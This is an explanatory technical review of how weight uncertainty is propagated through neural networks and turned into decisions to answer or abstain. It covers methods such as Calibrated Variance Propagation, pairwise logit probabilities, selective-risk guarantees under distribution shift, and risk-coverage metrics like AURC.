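Averaging predictions over only a few draws of the weights can be less accurate than running the network once with its mean weights. Wieczorek and colleagues tested ResNet-50 image classifiers that Shen and colleagues had trained with IVON on ImageNet. With every weight at its mean, the network classified 77.2% of the images correctly, compared with 76.4% for an average of two draws and 76.9% for an average of four. Each draw perturbs the weights and makes the network a little less accurate, and it takes several draws for averaging to make up for the loss.

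The variance is even harder to estimate from a few draws. For a Gaussian output, the typical error is about 80% of the true variance with four draws and still about 18% with 64.

### Three sources of variance in a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies weights by activations, and both can now be uncertain. Let a weight W have mean m_W and variance v_W, and let the activation a that it multiplies have mean m_a and variance v_a. If W and a are independent, the variance of their product is E[W²]·E[a²] − (E[W]·E[a])², which expands to

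Var(W·a) = m_W²·v_a + v_W·m_a² + v_W·v_a

- m_W²·v_a comes from uncertainty that the activation already carried.
- v_W·m_a² comes from uncertainty about the weight.
- v_W·v_a comes from both varying at once.

If the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and the activation has mean 3 and variance 1, the three terms in the variance of their product are 4, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 6.5. Marginal propagation adds these product variances over all of a unit's inputs and then adds the variance of its bias. If the weights are fixed, only the m_W²·v_a term remains, which is the marginal rule for input noise.

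The image has no uncertainty, so the only variance term left at the first layer is v_W·m_a², the weight variance times the squared pixel value. This term grows with the magnitude of the pixel values, whether or not the image resembles the training data.

With input noise, correlations between units begin in the first layer. If the image is exact and the weights are independent, as IVON assumes, the first-layer units of a fully connected network are uncorrelated because no two of them share a weight. Correlations then begin in the second layer, whose units all receive the same uncertain activations. Marginal propagation therefore loses no accuracy in the variance of each logit when there is a single hidden layer, although it ignores the covariances between logits. The variances also become wrong when there are more hidden layers.

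### Linearizing the network in its weights

The alternative to working layer by layer is to replace the whole network with its tangent in the weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J_θ(θ − θ*)

J_θ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, computed at the input x. If the weights have covariance Σ_θ, the logits have covariance

Σ_y = J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ

The formula from the previous section can be used with weights in place of pixels. If the weights are independent, it gives the variance of a logit as the sum, over all weights, of each weight's variance times the square of the logit's derivative with respect to that weight. It accounts for all correlations between hidden units but leaves out the effect of two factors varying at once. For the product above, it would give 6.25 instead of 6.5.

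Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give a reason to prefer this formula after a Laplace approximation. Laplace methods often replace the second derivatives in the Hessian with products of first derivatives, and Immer and colleagues argue that this already amounts to linearizing the network. The resulting Gaussian describes the weights of the linearized network, so that network should also be used for prediction. They find that predicting this way largely fixes the underfitting otherwise seen with Laplace methods.

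A small regression test by Weber and colleagues fits this argument. They trained a network on noisy samples of a sine wave and scored its predictions by their average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. With the full covariance matrix, and with the prior and noise level tuned for this score, linearization scored 0.51 and sampling 3.44. With only the diagonal, linearization scored 2.58 and sampling 2.50, so linearization's advantage disappeared.

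### Earlier methods

*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) used the three-term rule to train networks for regression. The forward pass computes a mean and a variance for each unit, using moment matching at every ReLU, and then the probability of the correct target. The backward pass computes how this probability depends on each weight's mean and variance, and updates both. On ten datasets, the method was much faster than other Bayesian techniques and predicted about as well.

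Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to variational training. They computed the expected loss by moment matching instead of sampling, which removes the noise from the gradients. Their full version, which keeps the covariances between hidden units, took about as long as drawing 300 samples, while the marginal version, which ignores them, took about as long as drawing one. To their surprise, the marginal version kept most of the full version's test performance.

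Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) moved propagation from training to test time in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*. In networks trained with dropout, they replaced the repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout with a calculation. If dropout removes each unit with probability p, a unit with activation a has variance p(1 − p)a², which they propagated to the output by linearization. On nine regression datasets, their method took 0.06 seconds, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 seconds for 10,000 Monte Carlo dropout samples, and it described the test data about as well on most of them.

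Postels and colleagues also tested a large network that labels every pixel of a street scene, propagating only variances to save memory. With dropout spread through the middle of the network, the propagated variance differed from the sampled variance by 94% on average. They attribute this to the dropped covariances, which also made methods that propagate only variances underestimate the spread from input noise. Propagation still ranked the pixels much as sampling did, and the error rate rose in nearly the same way whether they sorted pixels by propagated or sampled uncertainty. When they left pedestrians and cyclists out of training in a version with dropout only before the last layer, the average uncertainty rose most on those two classes.

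### Streamlining

*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson et al., 2024) separates the propagation from the method that produces the weight distribution. Its approach, which later work calls Streamlining, accepts a Gaussian over the weights from either a Laplace approximation or variational training. It applies the linear-layer rule, linearizes the nonlinear functions, then multiplies the output variance by one factor fitted on validation data.

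Li and colleagues applied their method to an image transformer with uncertain weights in its last two blocks. On CIFAR-100, with a Laplace approximation, the method had a negative log-likelihood of 0.43, compared with 0.52 for 50 samples. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 1.7%, compared with 11.4%. Part of the advantage may come from the fitted factor, since they describe fitting it only for their own method.

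The results on GPT-2 were much weaker. The three tasks were yes-or-no questions about text, for which predicting 50% every time gives a negative log-likelihood of 0.693. Streamlining scored 0.665, 0.694 and 0.706, so only the first result beats guessing. Sampling scored better than streamlining on two of the three tasks in Li and colleagues' table, although they say that their method systematically outperforms sampling here.

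In a comparison on small image networks, linearization did better than moment matching. Its accuracy on MNIST was 97.6%, versus 94.9% for moment matching.

### Calibrated Variance Propagation

Wieczorek and colleagues found that Streamlining improves calibration but not abstention. They attribute this to linearization, which leaves the means unchanged, so the variance affects the prediction only at the last step, where a factor shared by all inputs does not change their order by confidence. Differences in variance between inputs could still change that order, but in most of the tests they barely did.

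In Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), the variance affects the mean throughout the network. The method starts from IVON's independent weights and uses the three-term rule for linear layers.

For activation functions, CVP uses moment matching instead of tangents. The formulas for the ReLU and the GELU are exact if the incoming value is Gaussian, while those for the sigmoid and tanh are close approximations.

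**Normalization layers.** Transformers repeatedly apply LayerNorm, which takes the D activations that represent one token, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes the layer nonlinear, because the standard deviation depends on the activations themselves. Streamlining computes the standard deviation from the means μ alone. Noise spreads the activations further apart, so CVP uses the expected squared standard deviation:

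E[s²(x)] = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D)·v̄

where s²(μ) is the spread of the means and v̄ is the average variance of the activations. With this number fixed, LayerNorm becomes an affine layer. Suppose that s²(μ) is 1, v̄ is 0.5 and D is 768. The expected value is then about 1.5, so every centred mean is about 18% smaller than in the mean network, and the propagated variances are a third smaller than under Streamlining's rule. An input that causes more internal uncertainty therefore produces less extreme activations, which can lower the network's confidence in its answer.

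Wieczorek and colleagues compared both rules with sampling on synthetic activations and activations from trained transformers. CVP's rule was much closer to the sampling results in both cases. In the synthetic test, the error of Streamlining's rule grew with the variance of the activations.

**Attention.** An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token. The attention weights, together called the attention map, come from multiplying two other sets of vectors, the queries and the keys. Since both depend on the same uncertain activations, the linear-layer rule does not apply to their product. Like Streamlining, CVP computes the attention map from the means alone and treats it as fixed, so only the values carry variance. It multiplies this variance by the squared attention weights.

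This leaves out uncertainty about which tokens the network should attend to. It also treats the values of different tokens as independent, although they all pass through the same uncertain weights. As in other marginal methods, averaging many similar values therefore removes too much of the variance.

**Scaling factors.** Small errors of this kind accumulate with depth. If each layer lost a tenth of the variance, only about 8% would remain after 24 layers. In CVP, a wrong variance also shifts the mean in the next layer, and correcting the variance at the output cannot undo that. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore multiply the variance by a learned factor before activation functions and normalization layers. They fit these factors on held-out data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, keeping the rest of the network frozen.

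Some of the fitted factors are extreme, such as the one for the logits, which exceeds 100 on one benchmark and is below 0.1 on another. Because the final variance depends partly on these factors, its absolute size is a poor measure of how much the training data left undetermined. The held-out data also resemble the training data, so a good fit does not ensure that the variance is accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

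Finally, CVP draws samples of the logits, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. This adds almost no computation because the network runs only once. The variance affects abstention through these averaged probabilities, not as a separate uncertainty score.

### Results on abstention

Wieczorek and colleagues measured how many inputs each method could answer with an error rate of at most 0.5%. VQAv2 asks questions about photographs, and NLVR2 asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs. BEiT-3 and ViLT are transformers that process images and text together. The figures are percentages of inputs answered:

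| Benchmark | Mean network | Streamlining | Two samples | Four samples | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 2.4 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 39.2 | 36.7 | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small transformer | 16.8 | 19.9 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

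The clearest gain over the mean network is for ViLT, where coverage more than quadruples. The gain of 6.1 percentage points on NLVR2 is less certain because the standard errors are about 2.6 points. The evidence on NLVR2 is stronger at a permitted error rate of 1%, where coverage rises from 17.1% to 23.5%.

On ImageNet, temperature scaling reproduces much of CVP's apparent gain without using any variance. It divides all the logits by one fitted number, which raises the mean network's coverage from 7.1% to 10.2%. With a permitted error rate of 1%, CVP answers 23.8% of the images and the unscaled mean network answers 23.7%.

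CVP's lead over sampling the weights four times is within the standard errors on most benchmarks, but CVP is faster, taking 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one run with sampled weights. It roughly doubles memory use because it stores a variance for every weight and activation. On ImageNet its accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as Shen and colleagues got from the same networks by averaging 64 samples.

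The networks for VQAv2 and NLVR2 come from *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), which compared sampling from IVON's distribution with ordinary AdamW training. At a permitted error rate of 0.5%, sampling raised coverage by 7 to 9 percentage points on VQAv2 and by 9 to 14 on NLVR2. Weight uncertainty thus helped with abstention before it was propagated analytically, and CVP provides that benefit with less computation.

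### Which parts of CVP matter

Wieczorek and colleagues replaced or removed one part at a time to find out where the improvement comes from. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve, multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Version | Coverage at 0.5% error | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| CVP | 19.1% | 6.20 |
| Streamlining's LayerNorm rule | 16.3% | 6.34 |
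| Tangents for activation functions | 17.4% | 6.29 |
| One scaling factor, at the output | 16.6% | 6.48 |
| No scaling factors | 17.2% | 6.46 |
| Streamlining | 15.4% | 6.39 |
| Streamlining with a factor per layer | 15.6% | 6.35 |

Every part of CVP contributes, and the LayerNorm rule has the largest effect on coverage. Without the per-layer factors, CVP has a worse AURC than Streamlining. Letting the variance shift the means therefore seems to improve the overall ranking only if the variances are roughly the right size. This may also explain why Li and colleagues, who used moment matching without per-layer factors, found it worse than linearization.

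All of these results concern inputs that resemble the training data. Wieczorek and colleagues leave out-of-distribution detection and text generation to future work, and they tested only weight distributions from IVON. Li and colleagues briefly tested unfamiliar inputs by giving photographs of house numbers to a transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Its predictions were visibly more spread out over the classes than on CIFAR-10 images, but the paper shows this only in a plot and gives no detection rate.

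### Attempts on language models

Recent work on language models still relies mostly on sampling. Many of these methods build on LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Treating only these matrices as uncertain keeps the number of variances manageable. *BaLoRA* (2026) has a fast mode that uses the average weights, but it needs repeated sampled runs to estimate uncertainty. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses ten samples for each prediction.

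*TokUR* (2025) estimates uncertainty for each token of a model's reasoning by adding random noise to the model's weight matrices. The noise is confined to a few of each matrix's main directions, and the user sets its strength. The resulting spread shows how sensitive a token's probability is to changes in the weights, but the noise is not based on how uncertain the weights remain given the training data.

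In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) avoid sampled runs by placing the uncertainty on the activations instead of the weights. They run training text through the model and store the values that enter its activation functions. For a new input, each activation keeps its usual mean but gets a variance that grows with the distance from the stored values. Marginal linearization then propagates these variances to the logits in one pass.

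One test of propagated uncertainty used LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights. The stored values came from Wikipedia articles, and the task was to tell new Wikipedia passages from general web text. With more than about a thousand stored points, the propagated uncertainty separated the two sources better than any single rescaling of the logits could. A Laplace approximation of the last layer did no better than chance because its curvature estimate was close to zero.

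Bergna and colleagues note that the web text is probably familiar to LLaMA itself and unfamiliar only relative to the stored sample. The test therefore shows that the variance can detect a departure from a chosen reference set. It does not measure whether the model makes more mistakes on high-variance passages, which a rule for abstaining would require.

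## From output variance to a decision to answer or abstain

Propagation gives a mean and a covariance matrix for the outputs, but a rule for abstaining needs one number per input. How to obtain that number depends on whether the network predicts a quantity or a class.

### Thresholding the variance in regression

A regression network with one output has one variance, σ², which can serve as the uncertainty score. Suppose a network estimates a battery's health in percent, and an answer is good enough if it is within 2 points of the truth. If the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the chance of a good answer is 2Φ(2/σ) − 1, which is 95% at σ = 1 and 68% at σ = 2. This chance falls as the variance rises, so a threshold on the variance is also a threshold on the chance of a good answer. If the tolerance were instead a percentage of the predicted value, the score would have to be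 σ divided by the prediction.

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* points out that a score can sort predictions perfectly from worst to best while consistently underestimating the errors. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) found that ensembles of networks ranked their errors correctly but gave intervals that were too narrow. Because abstaining depends only on the order, such a variance is still useful as long as the engineer does not assume its size is accurate when setting the threshold.

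### Comparing two uncertain logits

In classification, the answer depends on which logit is highest, so the variance matters relative to the margin between the top two logits. A margin of 10 with a standard deviation of 2 is much safer than a margin of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, although its variance is four times as large. The sum of the logit variances would rank these two cases in the wrong order. It also counts noise that moves all the logits up or down together, which cannot change the predicted class.

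Petersen and colleagues use pairwise probabilities instead, because they know of no closed formula for the probability that one of many Gaussian logits is the largest. For two Gaussian logits X and Y there is an exact formula:

P(X > Y) = Φ( (μ_X − μ_Y) / √(Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)) )

The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap between the logits. For Cauchy logits with locations x_X and x_Y and scales γ_X and γ_Y, the formula is

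P(X > Y) = ½ + (1/π)·arctan( (x_X − x_Y) / (γ_X + γ_Y) )

The network worked by hand earlier has outputs of 3 and 1, so its margin is 2. The probability that the top class wins is then

- full Gaussian: the gap has variance 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, so Φ(2/2) = 0.84
- marginal Gaussian: the gap has variance 3 + 3 = 6, so Φ(2/2.45) = 0.79
- Cauchy: the scales are 3 and 1, so ½ + arctan(2/4)/π = 0.65

With a threshold of 0.8, the network answers under the full Gaussian calculation and abstains under the other two, although all three use the same logits. The full Gaussian value happens to be exact here. The top class wins whenever the second hidden unit is active, in 84% of draws, and the two logits tie otherwise.

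The Cauchy value is too low even for Cauchy noise, because the formula adds the two scales as if the logits were independent. The gap in this network is 2x₁, which has a scale of 2 instead of 4, so the probability is 0.75.

With ten classes, a natural score is the lowest of the nine pairwise probabilities that the top class's logit exceeds another class's. The lowest probability may not come from the class with the second-highest mean logit, because it also depends on the standard deviation of the gap. For example, a class with a mean logit 3 below the top and a standard deviation of 3 for the gap will exceed the top class more often than a class 2 below with a standard deviation of 1.

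A pairwise probability measures how often the network's answer would stay the same under the noise, not how likely the answer is to be correct. If a classifier reads the letter K as a 4 and small changes to the image do not alter its answer, the pairwise probability is close to 1.

### Entropy and averaged softmax

Petersen and colleagues use the pairwise probabilities to compute an entropy, which is high when no class clearly wins. With two classes and a pairwise probability p, it is

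−p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The three probabilities above give entropies of 0.44, 0.51 and 0.65. For two classes, entropy ranks inputs in the same order as the top class's pairwise probability. For ten classes, the 45 pairs must first be combined into one distribution, for example by adding up each class's nine probabilities of winning and dividing by 45. The entropy then also depends on how clearly the other classes beat one another, which does not affect whether the top class is right.

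Calibrated Variance Propagation combines variance and margin differently, by averaging the softmax over sampled logits. The table compares this score with the others for three two-class inputs. The last column shows the averaged softmax with every variance multiplied by ten.

| Input | Margin | Std. dev. of gap | Plain softmax | Pairwise probability | Averaged softmax | Averaged softmax, 10× variance |
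|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Worked network | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Input A has the highest pairwise probability but the lowest averaged softmax. The pairwise probability depends only on the ratio of the margin to the standard deviation, which is 2 for A and 1 for the others. The averaged softmax also depends on the size of the margin, because even a logit gap with no variance gives a softmax probability below 1.

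### What rescaling the variance can change

Some methods multiply every propagated variance by one fitted number c. Wieczorek and colleagues argued that this leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, but whether it does depends on the score.

Multiplying every predictive variance by the same constant c does not change how raw variance ranks the inputs, since every score is multiplied by c. The ranking by margin divided by standard deviation also stays the same, since every ratio is divided by √c. In both cases, the model accepts the same inputs as before if the threshold is scaled by the same factor as the scores. With more than two classes, the ranking by lowest pairwise probability is also unchanged, but the ranking by an entropy over all the pairs generally changes.

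For averaged softmax the claim is only approximate. In the table, B scores higher than A with the original variances but lower when the variances are ten times larger. The order follows the margin when variances are very small, and the margin divided by the standard deviation when they are very large. A fitted factor can therefore change which inputs the model accepts, for better or worse, unless all inputs have about the same variance.

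Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, note that dividing all the logits by a temperature does not change how inputs rank by the gap between their top two logits. It can change how they rank by top softmax probability when there are three or more classes, because that probability also depends on the other logits. This change in ranking is how temperature scaling could raise coverage on ImageNet in the tests of Calibrated Variance Propagation.

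Rounding can also create ties between inputs that the exact probabilities would rank. In double-precision arithmetic, Φ rounds to 1 once the margin exceeds about 8.3 standard deviations, so all such inputs tie. Thresholding the ratio of margin to standard deviation avoids this. The Cauchy probability approaches 1 much more slowly and is still about 0.97 when the margin is ten times the summed scales.

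### Dirichlet total variance

Another option is to measure the variance of the class probabilities instead of the logits. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter α_k for each class, and their sum α₀ is larger when the distribution is more concentrated. The mean probability of class k is p̂_k = α_k/α₀, and its variance is p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(α₀ + 1). Adding the variances of all the classes gives the total variance:

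V = (1 − Σ p̂_k²) / (α₀ + 1)

In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) use V to decide when to abstain. They train up to 50 networks from different random starting points, run them all on the same input, and choose the Dirichlet distribution that matches the mean and variance of their softmax outputs. V is roughly how much the networks' probabilities vary, summed over the classes. An engineer could also fit a Dirichlet distribution to softmax outputs computed from propagated logits.

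Like raw variance, V can be low when the margin is small. With two classes, a prediction of 90% and 10% with α₀ = 9 has V = 0.018, while a prediction of 50% and 50% with α₀ = 99 has V = 0.005. Ranking by V would put the even split first for acceptance, although half of such answers would be wrong. V is low here because the networks all make similar predictions, even though those predictions indicate that the input is ambiguous.

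V can also become useless for ranking inputs. Some networks output the α_k directly, and Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki show a training run on CIFAR-100 in which such a network gave all 100 classes equal probability while α₀ grew to about ten million. V was then almost zero for every image, and accuracy fell to 1%, no better than guessing. The usual calibration check would not have revealed this failure, because confidence fell along with accuracy. The calibration error was 0.25%, compared with 7.5% in a successful run.

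### Training with pairwise probabilities

Petersen and colleagues train with a pairwise loss that uses the output variance. It compares the true class with each other class and averages the results. If the loss for one pair is −ln P(true class beats rival), the network in the worked example has a loss of 0.17 when the top class is the true one. Doubling the margin or halving the standard deviation of the gap would reduce the loss to 0.02. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant would leave the loss unchanged, because the margin and the standard deviation would scale equally. On a misclassified training image the margin is negative, so a larger variance lowers the loss.

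Under linearization, the standard deviation of the gap between two logits is the noise level times the length of the gap's gradient. The loss therefore flattens the gap around training images that the network classifies correctly. But the gap between the logits for 4 and 9 must change sign between a correctly classified training image of a 4 and one of a 9. If the gap is nearly flat around both images, it has to be steep somewhere between them, so its variance is high for an image there.

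This supports the idea that training can leave the variance larger away from the data, but only for images between classes. An image of the letter K may not lie between two digits. The loss includes no letters, so the gap could be flat around them too.

### Setting the threshold

An engineer sets the threshold on held-out data, because training may have lowered the variance specifically on the training images. One option is to fix the coverage. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* sets the threshold at the score that 95% of held-out inputs fall below, so the model abstains on about 5% of familiar inputs. The engineer can instead fix a target error rate and choose the loosest threshold that meets it on the held-out data.

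Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki used a target error rate of 10% on DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images in seven classes. They set the threshold on separate images from those used for testing. Their ensemble of 50 networks answered 701 of the 1,002 test images and got 10.1% of those wrong, whereas its error rate on all 1,002 was 20.3%. The small overshoot is not surprising, because a threshold that just meets the target on one sample will often miss it slightly on another.

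Thresholds also do not carry over from one trained network to another. Across 50 networks that differed only in their random starting point, coverage at 10% error ranged from 56% to 69%.

### A guarantee on selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv guard against lucky samples by using an upper bound in place of the measured error rate. Suppose that the classifier answers n held-out inputs and gets k of them wrong. The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

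Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n inputs. If there are no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. For 100 answers with no errors and δ = 5%, b is 3.0%, so we can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 3%.

The algorithm sorts the m held-out inputs by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. It loosens the threshold if the bound is below the target error rate and tightens it otherwise. Each step halves the remaining range, so the algorithm tries about log₂ m thresholds. Each threshold is another chance of a lucky result, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a δ of 5%, there are ten thresholds, and each gets 0.5%. The bound is then 5.2% for no errors in 100 answers and 2.8% for five errors in 500.

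The proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search picks it using the same held-out data. Fixing a list of candidate thresholds beforehand and dividing δ by the length of the list avoids this problem.

The bounds that Geifman and El-Yaniv report for CIFAR-10 also look too low. With a target error rate of 1%, their classifier made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted held-out images. At 99.9% confidence, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, while the paper reports 0.99%. The error rate on separate test images was still below 1%, but the held-out data do not seem to support 99.9% confidence that the classifier meets the target.

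### Which step fails when the inputs change

The binomial formula assumes that future answers are as likely to be wrong as the held-out ones. This assumption fails when the inputs come from a different distribution.

Suppose a digit classifier's threshold accepts 80% of digits, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% of letters. Given 100 digits and 100 letters, the classifier answers 80 digits and 10 letters. On average, it makes 0.8 errors on the digits and 10 on the letters, so its selective risk is 12%. Collecting more held-out digits would bring the bound closer to 1% but provide no information about the letters.

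Conformal guarantees, which assume that every ordering of the examples is equally likely, fail in a similar way. Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods that are meant to give intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset when the test data resembled the training data. Under the most severe shifts, which included concrete older than any in the training set, the eleven methods that always gave an interval covered between 40% and 75% on average.

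### Guarantees under covariate shift

Recent guarantees allow for covariate shift, a restricted kind of change in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability that each answer is correct for a given input stays the same. The usual remedy is to weight each held-out example by the density ratio, which is the probability density of its input under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one.

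Suppose that 80% of the held-out photographs are sharp and 20% are blurred, and that the classifier's error rate is 1% on the sharp ones and 10% on the blurred ones. Its overall error rate is 2.8%. If half of the new photographs are blurred, each sharp held-out photograph gets a weight of 0.625 and each blurred one a weight of 2.5. The weighted error rate is 5.5%, which is what the classifier would have on the new photographs.

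Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, prove a guarantee of this kind for the average error among answered inputs. It holds for any sample size if the weights are known exactly, but if they are estimated, it holds only in the limit of large samples, as the estimates approach the true weights. The guarantee concerns an average over many repetitions, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's is meant to hold with high probability for the chosen threshold. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, extend high-probability guarantees to covariate shift.

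Estimating the weights is the main practical difficulty. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses similar weights but leaves a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights to future work. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, note that estimating the density ratio can be prohibitive for images, and propose a method that avoids estimating it directly.

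Their method returns sets of possible labels that contain the true one at a chosen rate, up to a small error. A model could abstain whenever the set has more than one label, but the guarantee would not cover the answers it still gives. If 90% of all sets contain the true label and half of the sets have a single label, all the misses could fall in that half, which would make the selective risk 20%.

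A procedure can also guarantee a low selective risk by answering almost nothing. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore require a guarantee on both risk and coverage, and let the procedure refuse if it cannot give one. They prove that if the engineer knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no valid procedure can be relied on to certify every achievable combination of risk and coverage, however much data it has. This becomes possible when the weights are known, but halving the gap between the required coverage and the highest achievable coverage takes about four times as many labelled examples.

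Liu and colleagues' procedure gave a guarantee in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when the weights were known, but in only 8 when they had to be estimated. None of these guarantees was false. When Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from Wikipedia passages to news articles, the procedure gave no guarantee.

Weighting also requires overlap, meaning the held-out data must include inputs like the new ones. Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted conformal method that abstains when it cannot give a finite interval. The method allows for an infinite error on the new input and gives that possibility the input's weight. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, a 95% interval has to be infinite. The method abstained on 85% of inputs under the most severe shifts, and knowing the exact weights did not reduce this rate. On the concrete data, its intervals contained the true value for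 only 67% of the few inputs it answered.

Letters shown to a digit reader break both conditions. Most letters resemble nothing in the held-out digits, so there are no examples to weight. When an O looks exactly like a zero, the same image has a different correct label, so the shift is no longer a covariate shift. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes a term for such label changes in its error bound, and notes that estimating it requires labels from the new distribution.

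Where no guarantee is available, a better ranking may still reduce errors. Heng and Soh compare an input's internal features with those of training examples that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Scores based on this comparison beat existing ones in their tests under covariate shift, but do not bound the error rate. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead test during deployment whether the risk has risen above its limit. The test needs no model of the shift, but it can raise an alarm only after errors have begun to accumulate.

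## How risk–coverage curves are drawn and scored

A single threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk. To compare uncertainty scores without settling on a threshold first, researchers compute both numbers at every possible threshold and plot them as a risk–coverage curve. This takes a labelled test set of N inputs and four steps:

1. Compute the uncertainty score of every input.
2. Sort the inputs from the lowest score to the highest.
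3. Answer only the first k inputs and divide the number of wrong answers by k. This is the selective risk R_k at coverage k/N.
4. Repeat for every k from 1 to N.

The ten-input example from the first section had three errors, one of them among the seven most certain answers. Suppose the errors are in third, eighth and tenth place:

| Inputs answered | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten inputs |
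|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The third column is the risk–coverage curve. It jumps at each error and falls as correct answers follow, so one confident error can produce a high peak on the left. At full coverage it equals the classifier's ordinary error rate, whichever confidence score is used.

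No threshold can separate inputs with equal scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the risk over every order of the tied inputs, so their order in the data file has no effect. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) do the same in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*.

### Five ways to score a curve

**AURC** is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average of the N selective risks:

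AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

In the example, the AURC is 18.7%. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk at a coverage chosen uniformly at random. A random ordering has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, which is 30% here.

**Excess AURC** is the model's AURC minus that of a perfect ordering, which is above zero because at high coverage the model has to answer inputs that it gets wrong. Placing the three errors last would give an AURC of 6.5%, so the excess is 12.2%. Both metrics come from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), which approximates the perfect AURC by r + (1 − r)·ln(1 − r) for a large test set with error rate r. One of the paper's classifiers had an error rate of about 29% on CIFAR-100, giving a perfect AURC of 4.8%. Rejecting the least certain half of the images reduced its error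 rate to about 6%, while a perfect ordering would have reduced it to zero.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also divides the excess by the gap between a random and a perfect ordering. The result is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. In the example it is 0.52.

**AUGRC** is the area under the curve in the last column, where the denominator is always the whole test set. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the plotted value the generalized risk. It equals selective risk times coverage and can never fall as coverage grows. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 10.5%, while averaging the ten values gives 12%. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that this choice can change a comparison. The two results differ by the error rate divided by twice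 the number of test inputs, so the choice cannot affect a comparison of two scores on the same classifier, and it hardly matters with thousands of inputs.

**Coverage at a fixed risk** is the largest coverage at which the selective risk is at or below a target. In the example, it is 70% for a target of 15% and 20% for a target of 10%. The tests of Calibrated Variance Propagation used this metric with a target of 0.5%.

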